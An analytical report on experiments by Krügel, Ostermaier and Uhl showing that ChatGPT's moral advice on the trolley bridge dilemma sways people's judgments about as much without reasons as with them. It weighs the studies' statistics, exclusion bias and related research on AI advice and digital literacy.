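# Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl on ChatGPT's moral advice with and without reasons

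## The earlier studies and the question they left open, 2022 to April 2023

In May 2023, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl tested whether advice from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, sways people's judgment of a moral dilemma because of the reasons given with it. The advice swayed people about as much without reasons, and this was also true when it came from an unnamed "moral advisor".

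In a paper of April 2023 (the 2023 study), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl showed people contradictory moral advice from ChatGPT and found that the participants tended to follow it. They released their follow-up experiment as a preprint, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), and the journal *AI and Ethics* then published it as *Justification optional* (2026). The preprint gives their addresses as the University of Hohenheim in Stuttgart and Zeppelin University in Friedrichshafen, while the journal version lists Hohenheim and Kiel University.

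### The trolley dilemmas

Both experiments use the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson extended in 1976. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch dilemma, a bystander can send it down another track, where it will kill one person. In the bridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path, which will stop the trolley but kill him.

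Both dilemmas set one death against five. Utilitarianism judges an act by its consequences for everyone's welfare, so it tends to favor the sacrifice in both. Ethics in the tradition of Immanuel Kant limits what one may do to a person for the sake of others, and it forbids using anyone merely as a means. Pushing the stranger plainly breaks that rule, because the plan depends on his body stopping the trolley. The switch case is less clear for a Kantian. The person on the side track plays no part in the rescue, since the five would survive just as well if that track were empty, but the bystander still sends a deadly trolley toward someone who was safe.

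Most people approve of the switch, but the common claim that most disapprove of the push is less certain. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged over countries, 81% would throw the switch and 51% would push. The volunteers skewed young, male and educated, and younger generations accept the push more readily, so the 51% figure probably overstates approval in the general public. In every country, though, people endorsed the switch more than the push.

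People disagree about the push, which makes it useful for an experiment on advice because opinion could shift in either direction. More people already approve of the switch, so advice has less room to raise approval.

### Two studies without arguments

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl studied simpler machines before they studied ChatGPT. In *Zombies in the Loop?* (2022), they asked whether people take moral advice from an algorithm that they have no good reason to trust. Krügel and Uhl were then at Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt in Bavaria, Krügel was also at the TUM School of Governance in Munich, and Ostermaier was at the University of Southern Denmark. In March 2021, the three recruited 2,017 US residents for three online experiments and kept the 1,593 who correctly answered a question about what they had read.

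Each participant faced a choice between a friend and a stranger. Some played a recruiter with one job to fill, some a prosecutor deciding which of two suspicious firms to raid, and some a health official with one place to give on a kidney waiting list. The advice was a single line without a reason, such as "According to the advisor, it is acceptable to hire your friend." Participants then marked on a scale from 0 to 100 how far they leaned toward the stranger, and anything under 50 counted as a decision for the friend.

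| Who gave the advice | Decided for the friend after advice that this was acceptable | Decided for the friend after advice that it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial human | 43% | 23% |
| Algorithm imitating impartial humans | 34% | 20% |
| Algorithm with an unknown basis | 32% | 21% |
| Algorithm imitating convicted criminals | 36% | 15% |
| Convicted criminal | 27% | 28% |

People ignored the criminal and followed the algorithm that supposedly imitated criminals. This contrast is a little weaker than it looks, because the researchers ran the algorithm groups first and the human criminal groups afterwards, so they did not randomly assign participants to advisors. The later groups also had noticeably more men. But the researchers did randomly assign the advice within each row, and those comparisons show fairly clearly that a machine's verdict without reasons shifted decisions, even when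 participants had been warned about the machine. For the algorithm with an unknown basis, the shift in decisions fell just short of statistical significance, but the shift on the 100-point scale was significant.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl also cite their next paper, *Algorithms as partners in crime* (2023), as a case of people following machines that give no arguments, but this describes it loosely. The paper studied whether humans and machines correct each other's bad decisions. According to slides for a later talk, *AI-Powered Moral Advisors* (Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel, 2023), participants played a game in which one player starts with 10 units and another decides how many to take. In some versions a third party, human or algorithm, also named an amount, and the smaller of the two amounts counted. People asked for similar amounts whether the third party who could limit them was a human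 or an algorithm. When the roles switched and people could limit the algorithm, they tended to take advantage of its bad decisions instead of correcting them. Nobody in this game received a moral recommendation, and a player could profit by going along with the machine. So of the two papers, only *Zombies in the Loop?* is much of a precedent for advice-taking.

### ChatGPT's contradictory answers

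Unlike both of these algorithms, a chatbot can argue. On December 14, 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it the trolley question in several wordings, including "Would it be right to sacrifice one person to save five others?", and started a new conversation each time (*ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, 2023). They write in an earlier version of the paper, *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (2023), that the first answer favored the sacrifice and that later answers took either side as they kept rephrasing the question. They kept three answers for the sacrifice and three against. These six answers show that ChatGPT contradicted itself, but they did not report how often it took each side.

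In Science Media Centre Spain's *Reaction* (2023), Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist in Madrid, explained the contradictions in ChatGPT's moral advice. A language model continues a text with words that are probable given the preceding words, and small changes at the start can produce a completely different continuation. He concluded that the answer is in effect random for someone seeking moral advice.

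These results all come from one early model, and later models behave differently. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) put each dilemma 1,000 times to two OpenAI models from 2024 and required a yes or no. GPT-4o never recommended the push and answered no 89% of the time. Its answers on the switch were still divided, with 42% yes and 31% no. The other model, o1-mini, which works through a problem before answering, recommended the switch 99% of the time and the push 40% of the time, and refused to answer about the push in a third of cases.

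These figures also depend on the wording. A replication, *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), compared four versions of the prompts. OpenAI's reasoning models gave stable answers on the switch dilemma, but on the push dilemma one of them, o3-mini, answered yes 2% of the time under one wording and 71% under another. GPT-4o never answered yes to the push under any of the four versions.

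Outside the trolley problem, van Nuenen (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested four models from several companies on everyday moral conflicts. Superficial rewording flipped 7.5% of their verdicts, barely more than asking the same question twice did. Retelling the conflict from another point of view flipped 24.3%. So the crude contradictions of December 2022 have disappeared, but a subtler sensitivity to phrasing lasted at least into the models of 2025. Neither affects the 2023 study's findings about people, since its participants read six fixed texts.

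### The 2023 study

On December 21, one week after collecting the answers, the authors (still at Ingolstadt and Southern Denmark) recruited 1,851 US residents from an online panel. Each person read one of the two dilemmas and a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer, then judged on the same screen whether the sacrifice was right. The experiment's 24 conditions combined two dilemmas, advice for or against the sacrifice, two ways of naming the source, and three versions of each piece of advice. In half of the conditions, the authors named ChatGPT and explained that it was an AI chatbot built with deep learning to imitate human conversation. In the rest, they removed every reference to ChatGPT and attributed the same text to a moral advisor.

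After making their judgment, participants answered two comprehension questions, one about who had given the advice and one about what it was. Only 767 people, 41% of those recruited, got both right, and the authors excluded everyone else from the analysis.

In the bridge dilemma, whether a majority approved of the push depended on the advice. Of those who read a moral advisor's case for the push, 72% approved of it, compared with 17% of those who read the case against. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* restates the figures with ChatGPT named as the source as 63% and 25%. The swing (approval after advice for the sacrifice minus approval after advice against it) was 55 percentage points for the moral advisor and 38 for ChatGPT. Advice from both sources also moved judgments in the switch dilemma.

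Krügel and colleagues interpreted this as almost the same influence whoever the source was, and concluded that telling people they are dealing with a bot does not protect them. They recommended better digital literacy, meaning an understanding of how chatbots work and where they fail. Their interpretation is fair for the switch dilemma but less well supported for the bridge dilemma, where the swing was 17 points smaller when ChatGPT was named. The p-value for that difference was 0.054, just above the conventional cutoff of 0.05. It is safer to conclude that disclosure left most of the influence in place and may have weakened it somewhat.

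Exclusions removed 59% of the sample, compared with about 20% in the 2022 experiments. The authors had registered the exclusion rule before seeing the data, and people who never took in the advice can't reveal much about its influence. But random assignment makes groups comparable only before people drop out, and these participants were excluded based on questions that came after the judgment. If participants who agreed with the advice remembered it better than those who rejected it, the exclusions would have made the swing look bigger than it was. This probably doesn't account for all of a 38-point swing, let alone a 55-point one, but it's a reason not to rely on the exact numbers, which also describe only attentive readers rather than the whole panel.

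The study also asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80% said yes. This is weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than it seems. No group judged without advice, so nobody knows what people would have thought otherwise. But if advice on each side moved people equally, the 38-point swing means that it changed the judgment of roughly one person in five, which is about the share who admitted that it had.

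The better evidence comes from which participants admitted being influenced. From each answer, the authors worked out how that person thought they would have judged without the advice. If the people who had been swayed knew it, these hypothetical judgments should have been similar whichever advice they had read. Instead, the advice still made a clear difference in both dilemmas and for both sources. The difference was significantly smaller than in the actual judgments in only one of the four comparisons, the bridge dilemma with the moral advisor. Many participants had apparently adopted the view they had read and now regarded it as their own.

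Only 67% of participants thought the others would have judged the same without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others. *Zombies in the Loop?* had found the same asymmetry. About three quarters of its participants thought they would have judged the same on their own, while more than half thought most others would not have.

### The missing comparison

None of this shows why people followed the advice. All six of ChatGPT's answers gave reasons for their recommendation, and the authors thought the arguments well phrased but not very deep. Before running the experiment, they had recognized that readers might find the reasoning shallow and dismiss the advice, that they might find it convincing, or that the mere presence of an argument, good or bad, might give the recommendation weight. A large swing in judgments rules out wholesale dismissal but is consistent with the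 other two possibilities. It is also consistent with plain deference, where a person adopts a view because an advisor recommends it and the reasons hardly matter.

The difference between being persuaded and deferring affects how worried one should be. Someone persuaded by an argument has at least weighed it, and can change their mind if they meet a better one. Someone who defers will follow good and bad advice alike, and improving the chatbot's reasoning would not improve their judgment.

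*Zombies in the Loop?* hints that advice can sway people without reasons, since one-line verdicts shifted decisions there. The shifts were smaller than with ChatGPT, between 11 and 21 points for the three algorithms. ChatGPT's arguments might explain the difference, but so might the dilemmas, because people may hold firmer views about hiring a friend than about pushing a stranger off a bridge, or the reverse. Comparing the three versions of each answer doesn't help either, as every version included an argument.

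Settling the question requires giving all participants the same dilemma and recommendation, but including arguments for the recommendation for some (reasoned advice) and leaving them out for others (unreasoned advice). By September 2023, Ostermaier and colleagues were presenting this comparison at a seminar.

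## The experiment of May 2023: design, results and strength of the evidence

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl ran this comparison in May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release. They left out the switch dilemma and kept the bridge dilemma, where advice had influenced people more in the 2023 study. They also reduced ChatGPT's six answers to two, one arguing for the sacrifice and one against it.

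Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl made the unreasoned version of each answer by deleting the sentences in which ChatGPT argued for its recommendation. As before, they told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and the others that it came from a moral advisor. They randomly assigned each participant to one of eight conditions, which combined two recommendations, two versions and two sources. Participants read the advice and said whether pushing the stranger was the right thing to do. The analysis covers the 1,269 people who answered the comprehension questions correctly.

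The researchers preregistered the experiment, filing their plan before they collected the data. According to *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, they had conjectured that people follow a chatbot because it gives reasons. Reasoned advice should then have moved people more, but they found no such effect. This null result is a bit more believable because it contradicts what they expected.

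| Source and version of the advice | People in the analysis | Approved of the push after advice for it | Approved of the push after advice against it | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, reasoned | 332 | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, unreasoned | 315 | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor, reasoned | 334 | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor, unreasoned | 288 | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

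In all eight conditions, at least 70% of participants agreed with the advice they had read. The two rows for reasoned advice also amount to a replication of the 2023 study, with new participants, larger groups and similar results. ChatGPT's swing was 43 points, up from 38, and the moral advisor's was 57, up from 55.

Giving reasons did not visibly make the advice more persuasive. ChatGPT's recommendation to push persuaded 70% of readers with arguments and 77% without them, while the moral advisor's persuaded 75% and 78%. The pattern was the same for ChatGPT's advice against pushing, but the moral advisor's advice against pushing persuaded one percentage point more readers when it included arguments. Readers had noticed the arguments, since they rated advice with reasons as more plausible, but their moral judgments did not shift accordingly.

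### How much reasons could still matter

The preprint concludes that advice with an argument influenced judgments no more than advice without one. But a finding of "no significant difference" doesn't prove that the two had the same influence. A significance test gives the probability that a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance if the true gap were zero. When that probability is above 5%, researchers by convention don't treat the gap as established. A real effect can easily fail this test if the groups are small, so it is more useful to work out which effects the data rule out.

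This report's own rough calculation uses the published percentages and group sizes. ChatGPT's swing was 43 points with reasons and 54 without, so reasons appear to have reduced it by 11 points. The uncertainty of each percentage depends on the number of people behind it, since a share p among n people has a sampling variance of p(1 − p)/n. If each row of the table divides evenly between advice for and against the push, there were about 166 people per condition with reasons and 157 or 158 without.

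- Variance of the swing with reasons: (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.27 × 0.73)/166 ≈ 0.00245
- Variance of the swing without reasons: (0.77 × 0.23 + 0.23 × 0.77)/157.5 ≈ 0.00225
- Standard error of the difference: √(0.00245 + 0.00225) ≈ 0.069, or 6.9 points
- 95% confidence interval: −11 ± 1.96 × 6.9, or about −24 to +2 points

(Over many repetitions of a study, 95% of such intervals would contain the true value.) For the moral advisor, the difference is −2 points, with an interval from about −15 to +11. The even split is an assumption, but dividing every row in the ratio of the whole sample (681 people with advice for the push to 588 with advice against it) shifts these limits by less than a point.

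With ChatGPT, the data are compatible with reasons doing anything from increasing the swing by about 2 points to reducing it by about 24. Within the ChatGPT groups, the experiment would have detected a difference four times out of five only if it was about 19 points or more. The results therefore don't rule out a small effect of reasons.

Pooling the two sources makes the result more informative. If reasons work about the same way whoever gives them, the best estimate of their effect is the average of the two differences, −6.5 points, with an interval from about −16 to +3. A benefit of more than about 3 points is then hard to reconcile with the data, and 3 points is small compared with the average swing of 56 points without reasons. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that these particular arguments didn't help much, but weaker evidence that they made no difference, because they may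 have hurt. An argument gives readers something to disagree with, though the experiment can't show whether anyone reacted that way.

### Whether the source matters

The same arithmetic gives less support to a second claim in the preprint, that ChatGPT's influence was about the same as a moral advisor's. With reasoned advice, ChatGPT's swing was 14 points smaller, with an interval from 1 to 27 points (p ≈ 0.04). With unreasoned advice, it was only 5 points smaller, which could easily be chance. The average of the two gaps is 9.5 points, and its interval only just excludes zero. Because the published percentages are whole numbers, rounding alone could determine whether that interval includes zero.

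But this was the second experiment to show such a gap, after the 17-point gap in the 2023 study. The swing was smaller for ChatGPT in all three comparisons on the bridge dilemma. The average gap, weighted by precision, is about 11 points, with an interval from 3 to 19. This is again a rough calculation, but it suggests that naming ChatGPT reduces the swing by about a fifth.

However, the switch dilemma in the 2023 study showed no such gap, and Wolff (2026), in *What Should (A)I Do*, a dissertation with four studies of moral advice, found no meaningful difference between AI and human advisors. The gap may be specific to the bridge dilemma or to how the authors described their two sources. Either way, most of ChatGPT's influence remained despite disclosure, which matters more in practice than whether the remaining share is 80% or 100%.

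It is also unclear what participants took the moral advisor to be. *Justification optional* describes the choice as one between a chatbot and "another human", but participants saw only the label "moral advisor". When Ostermaier and colleagues presented the 2023 study at the September seminar, a slide described the version without ChatGPT's name as a "covert AI-system". That description is accurate, since ChatGPT wrote all the advice. Some participants probably imagined a person, and others may have suspected a program. The word "moral" could also have given the advisor more influence than an ordinary stranger would have. Because the experiment compares a named chatbot with an advisor whose title is vague but respectable, it can't establish much about how chatbots compare with humans as advisors.

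Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl posted the preprint on January 3, 2025, some twenty months after the experiment. The journal version, *Justification optional*, followed in 2026 with the same 1,269 people and the same main finding, but more careful wording. In the preprint's title, ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments, whereas in the journal version's full title it "can still influence" them. Given the confidence intervals, the milder verb is no better or worse suited to the question of whether reasons matter, because the shift in judgments was never in doubt statistically. The doubts about that shift concern which participants remained in the sample.

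### The people who failed the questions

As in the 2023 study, participants answered the comprehension questions after making their judgment, so the advice could have affected who passed. There are signs that it did, since 681 of the people who passed had read advice for the push and 588 had read advice against it. If participants were equally likely to get either kind of advice, and equally likely to pass whichever they read, a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in a hundred tries.

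The cause could be harmless, for example if the text in favor of the sacrifice stated its recommendation more clearly. It would be more worrying if people's own views had affected their memory of the advice. As in the 2023 study, losing people who rejected the advice and then misremembered it would inflate the swing.

*How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results* (2022) documents this problem in a survey experiment with much the same design. Participants read an invented news story about either an economic decline or a time of prosperity, then said which of the two it described. Their answers partly reflected what they already believed about the economy. Dropping those who answered wrongly therefore mixed these beliefs with the effect of the story, and seemed to confirm a hypothesis that was probably false. The paper recommends testing attention before the treatment,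 so that the treatment can't affect the answers.

The exclusions could also have produced the null result on reasons if they inflated the swing more in one condition than in the other. If they raised it equally with and without reasons, the comparison between the two would still hold. An unequal effect is plausible, because someone who reads several sentences of argument and rejects them has probably understood which side they supported, while someone who rejects a brief recommendation may have forgotten it a minute later. The exclusions would then remove more dissenters from the groups given advice without reasons, making that advice look more influential than it was.

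The group sizes differ slightly in that direction, with 666 readers of reasoned advice and 603 readers of unreasoned advice in the analysis. A difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time under equal assignment. But only a large bias could hide a substantial benefit from giving reasons. If reasons added 10 points to ChatGPT's swing, and readers of the reasoned version passed the questions equally often whether or not they agreed with it, people who followed the unreasoned advice would have had to pass about 1.7 times as often as people who rejected it to produce the published figures. For a benefit of 20 points, the ratio would have to be about 2.1.

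A ratio of 1.7 is large, but not absurd given that questions of this kind removed 59% of the sample in the 2023 study. So the exclusions might hide a modest benefit of reasons, but probably not a big one. They are a more serious problem for the size of the swing, because a bias would distort it even if it were the same in both versions.

The four groups in the table resembled each other after the exclusions. Their average ages ranged from 43 to 46, between 57% and 63% of them were women, and their scores for how ethical they considered themselves were nearly identical. This is mildly reassuring, but nobody asked participants what they thought of the push before they read the advice, and that is the characteristic that matters. A better check would be to analyze everyone in their randomly assigned group, whether or not they passed. Including inattentive readers would weaken the effect, but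 it would keep the groups comparable. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl offer their data on request, so someone could still run this analysis if the files include the people who failed.

### One dilemma and two texts

Like the 2023 study, the experiment had no group that judged the dilemma without advice. The swing therefore shows how far apart the two recommendations left people, but not how far each one moved them. The midpoint between the two approval rates lies between 46% and 50% in every row of the table, close to the 51% approval that Awad and colleagues found among website visitors. That would fit the two recommendations moving people about equally in opposite directions, but the visitors were a different population. The missing group matters less for the question of reasons, because one can compare reasoned and unreasoned advice directly.

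The narrow choice of texts is a bigger limitation. The experiment used only one text for each side of the dilemma, so the confidence intervals reflect uncertainty about how other people would respond to the same two texts, not about how people would respond to other arguments. Krügel and colleagues thought ChatGPT's arguments rather shallow, so it would not be surprising if those arguments added nothing to a recommendation. The experiment doesn't show whether good arguments would add something, a pressing question now that chatbots argue much better than they did in December 2022.

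Cutting the arguments also made the advice shorter, so the two versions differ in length as well as in reasoning. Shorter advice may seem more confident or be easier to take in. Either could have offset any effect of the arguments, making it look as if neither length nor reasoning mattered. A third version, padded with neutral sentences to the length of the original, would have separated the effect of length from that of the arguments.

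The outcome measure may also have missed an effect. The published percentages count who approved of the push, so they wouldn't show whether an argument made people surer of an answer they would have given anyway. *Zombies in the Loop?* had already encountered this problem with one of its algorithms. Reasons also had limited room to increase agreement, because more than three quarters of readers agreed with the advice without them, and the rest may have been people no argument would persuade.

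Finally, readers of the unreasoned advice could easily supply the reasons themselves. The dilemma already includes the main argument for the push, that one death will prevent five, and most people can work out what is wrong with throwing a man off a bridge. People might therefore care a good deal about reasons and still gain nothing from having ChatGPT spell out the obvious ones. A dilemma with less familiar considerations, where the advisor knows something the reader doesn't, would be a harder test of whether reasons are dispensable.

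## The authors' explanation and their call for digital and ethical literacy, 2025 and 2026

About as many people followed the advice without reasons as with them, so Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl needed an explanation that didn't depend on reasons. In *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, they suggest that a moral dilemma is a burden and that any advice relieves people of it. Someone who has to choose between killing a stranger and letting five people die would rather not choose at all, so the person follows a recommendation and then finds reasons for having followed it.

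The last step is after-the-fact rationalization, an idea the authors take from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. In 2001, Haidt argued that people usually reach moral judgments by quick intuition and reason about them afterwards, more like a lawyer defending a client than a judge seeking the truth. He also thought that a friend or acquaintance could shift someone's judgment just by stating a verdict, without any argument. Krügel and colleagues extend this to advisors the person has never met, including a machine.

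### Ratings of authority and plausibility

Their evidence comes from participants' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6, of how much authority the advisor had and how plausible the advice was. The table shows the averages for reasoned advice. The last row is a rough calculation from the other plausibility ratings and the share of people who followed each source.

| Ratings of reasoned advice | ChatGPT | Moral advisor |
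|---|---|---|
| Authority, among people who followed the advice | 2.79 | 3.19 |
| Plausibility, among people who followed the advice | 4.31 | 3.79 |
| Plausibility, among all participants | 3.95 | 3.76 |
| Plausibility, among people who rejected the advice (calculated) | about 3.1 | about 3.7 |

People who followed ChatGPT's advice attributed less authority to their advisor than those who followed the moral advisor did, but they found the advice more plausible. The text was identical, so better arguments can't explain the difference. This fits rationalization, since someone who has followed an advisor with little authority needs another justification and can find one by deciding that the advice made sense.

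However, these ratings come only from people who followed the advice, and the named source affected who followed it. Suppose some readers distrusted chatbots and followed ChatGPT only if they found its argument good. People who followed ChatGPT would then rate the advice as more plausible than those who followed the moral advisor did, even if nobody was rationalizing. Among all participants, whom the researchers had assigned at random, the gap shrinks from 0.52 points to 0.19. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, which would not be unusual on this scale, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.19 between groups of about 330 people.

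In the calculated row, people who rejected ChatGPT's advice found it much less plausible than those who followed it, while for the moral advisor the two groups hardly differed. People may have rationalized in both directions, with those who rejected ChatGPT's advice justifying themselves by calling it implausible. Or they may have judged ChatGPT by its argument and the moral advisor by its title, which is nearly the opposite of what the authors conclude. But if readers had relied on ChatGPT's arguments, removing them should have reduced its influence, and it didn't. We can't tell from the ratings whether people agreed with the advice first or found it plausible first.

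The experiment also didn't measure relief or distress, so the first half of the explanation has no direct evidence. If advice relieves a burden, people who find the dilemma hardest should follow it most, and they should feel better afterwards. Ostermaier said in an interview for the University of Southern Denmark (Jørgensen 2023, *How does ChatGPT deal with moral dilemmas?*) that the authors had "a hunch" that uncertain users are easier to influence. That can be tested, but confirming it wouldn't show that relief is the reason, because uncertain people have other good reasons to listen to advice. Someone answering a hypothetical trolley dilemma in an online questionnaire also has a fairly light burden to relieve. The journal abstract of *Justification optional* is suitably cautious and suggests only that advice "might offer" an easy escape.

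### Other reasons to follow advice

People could simply be in the habit of taking advice. Wolff describes AI advice as a shortcut that people use to save effort in moral decisions. In part of Wolff's dissertation, participants made a decision, received advice from an AI or a human, and then decided again. They changed their minds considerably more often when the advice opposed their first choice, and those who found the advice helpful were more likely to change. This fits poorly with the relief explanation, because participants had already made the choice that advice was supposed to spare them, though they may still have felt uneasy about it.

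Following advice can also be reasonable. Somebody who is unsure about the push might treat a moral advisor's opinion as evidence, just as a patient might accept a doctor's recommendation without hearing the reasons. ChatGPT's advice was poor evidence because its answers contradicted each other, but each participant saw only one answer and couldn't have known this. In the 2023 study, however, many participants seemed to think they would have held their adopted view anyway. This counts against the idea that they knowingly deferred to an advisor, because they should have remembered doing so. Rationalization would explain their belief better, but so would a poor memory for their own doubts.

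Participants may also have guessed that the researchers wanted them to agree, because seeing one recommendation and then a question about the same matter is a fairly strong hint. *Zombies in the Loop?* provides some evidence against this, as advice from a convicted criminal had practically no effect there. If people merely did what the screen suggested, they should have followed the criminal too. The result also counts against the claim that any advice will do, since a criminal's recommendation offers just as easy a way out of a dilemma. It doesn't rule out either explanation, because that experiment used different dilemmas and participants might have guessed that they were supposed to reject a criminal's advice.

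On this evidence, ordinary deference, which is partly habitual and partly reasonable, explains the results at least as well as relief does. People could still rationalize their view afterward, since they can invent reasons for it no matter how they came to hold it.

### Giving up "I don't know"

Experiments from July 2026 tested whether an available answer stops people from leaving a question open, which is close to the authors' idea. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in an Italian cartoon. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the AI model would almost always get wrong, so people couldn't gain much by relying on it.

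| Experiment | Share of "I don't know" responses without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a, live AI answers on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b, prerecorded AI answers on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3, money at stake, with reminders | 41% | 8% |
| 4, AI answers shown automatically, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
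| 4, AI answers shown automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, people with AI got 9% of the questions right, compared with 28% for people without it, so some must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. In the second experiment, people with AI nevertheless had an average confidence of 76 on a 100-point scale, compared with 30 for those without it. Paying 10 cents for a correct answer and deducting 10 cents for a wrong one made people request AI advice less often and answer more accurately, but it restored only a little of their willingness to abstain.

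Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and if they believed that AI usually gets such things right, answering with confidence was a reasonable mistake. The researchers leave open whether people trusted the AI, felt that having an answer made it easier to commit themselves, or took the AI's fluency as a sign that they themselves knew enough.

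The fourth experiment comes closest to the bridge experiment, because people in both received advice they hadn't asked for. Both suggest that giving people an answer can end their hesitation. But a question about a film has a correct answer that an advisor might know, and many people doubt that the bridge dilemma has one. Being unsure about the color of a cartoon turtle also causes little discomfort. If people give up "I don't know" this readily over trivia, the discomfort of a moral dilemma may not be needed to explain why they follow moral advice. The effect of the small payments also suggests that people might be more careful in a moral decision with real consequences, which neither set of experiments tested.

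### Developers, labels and refusals

Whatever the mechanism, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl worry that if people follow a chatbot's moral advice without needing reasons, its developers gain power over moral judgments without having to convince anyone.

This concern has become more serious as chatbots have become more consistent. When ChatGPT argued for the sacrifice in one conversation and against it in the next, its effects on different users could partly cancel out, but a chatbot that always recommends the same thing pushes everyone in the same direction. Pfeffer and colleagues found that o1-mini recommended the switch far more consistently than GPT-4o, even though OpenAI released its first o1 models only four months after GPT-4o. They ask whether developers' own ethical judgments played a role, or whether counting lives is easier than respecting rights for models trained to reason. Their data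 can't distinguish between these explanations. They also point out that people trust the ChatGPT brand, not a particular version, so users may not notice when an update changes the advice. They want continuous monitoring of models' moral reasoning, with public reports.

Companies now publish some of their intentions for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, models should give thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions without promoting an agenda. This is close to the balanced answers Krügel and colleagues recommended in 2023. Publishing the rule lets outsiders criticize it, but they still have to test whether the models comply. Even a model with no agenda could give the same verdict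 to everyone who asks for a yes or no.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl don't think labelling AI advice is enough. Ostermaier told Jørgensen that people who call for transparency assume users will act responsibly once they know they are dealing with AI, but ChatGPT kept most of its influence even when participants knew the advice came from it.

Developers could also make chatbots decline moral questions. The authors considered this in 2023 but saw a practical limit, in that a chatbot might not recognize a dilemma and a naive user wouldn't notice. The Decoder's *ChatGPT influences users' judgment more than people think* quotes this point. A chatbot can learn to recognize a trolley problem more easily than the moral question in a request for help with a glowing reference for a mediocre colleague. The refusals that Pfeffer and colleagues recorded most likely occurred because a filter reacted to the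 violence of the push. Such a filter would miss most everyday dilemmas, which involve no violence.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl had already called for digital literacy in 2023, and the new experiment led them to add ethical literacy, a considered moral stance of one's own. People had followed the moral advisor as readily as the chatbot, so knowing about chatbots couldn't be enough to protect users. They wrote in the preprint that protecting users "takes" both kinds of literacy, and in the journal article that it "may take" both. The journal article's wording is better, because the experiment tested neither kind of literacy.

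Ostermaier told Jørgensen that users should, for example, ask ChatGPT for the cons if it has given them the pros, check with another bot, search for information themselves and perhaps talk to other people. He wanted schools to start teaching this. The advice is sensible, but the follow-up experiment complicates the first suggestion. If people respond to recommendations more than to arguments, hearing the other side may help mainly by giving them a second recommendation that cancels out the first.

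### Whether digital literacy helps

Researchers have since tested digital literacy teaching, though mostly on questions with correct answers. The results are mixed and depend a good deal on what the teaching consists of.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned high school seniors to a control group or a group that read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. Both groups then solved math puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. Students adopted the wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time, and reading the text didn't reduce this. It did make students ignore more of the correct recommendations.

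Urging people to be skeptical has worked no better. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau tested this on people who classified images with increasingly bad AI advice. According to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a summary from their German research center, TRR 318, the calls for skepticism didn't improve performance and tended to worsen it.

Practice seems more promising. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave people a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which they played a language model going through the stages of its training. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. Afterwards, a chatbot asked participants to donate to charity, tried to get money from them for no stated purpose, or steered them toward a particular hotel. Among the 274 people in the analysis, the tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. The 95% confidence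 interval runs from 4% to 65%, so the true effect could be tiny or large, and participants were not using real money.

This is the most encouraging result for the authors' proposal, because the tutorial changed people's behavior and not just their knowledge. But participants' scores on an AI literacy questionnaire didn't explain the effect, so it is unclear what protected them. The tutorial also reduced legitimate persuasion, in the charity and hotel scenarios. For moral advice, that could mean people ignore a chatbot even when its advice is good.

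In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop in which they practiced checking and revising a chatbot's work. Two days later, pupils solved science problems with a chatbot, and some of the suggested prompts left out important information. After using such a prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the control group. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. However, the school timetable determined which classes attended, and the analysis left out 27 workshop pupils who missed the test, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

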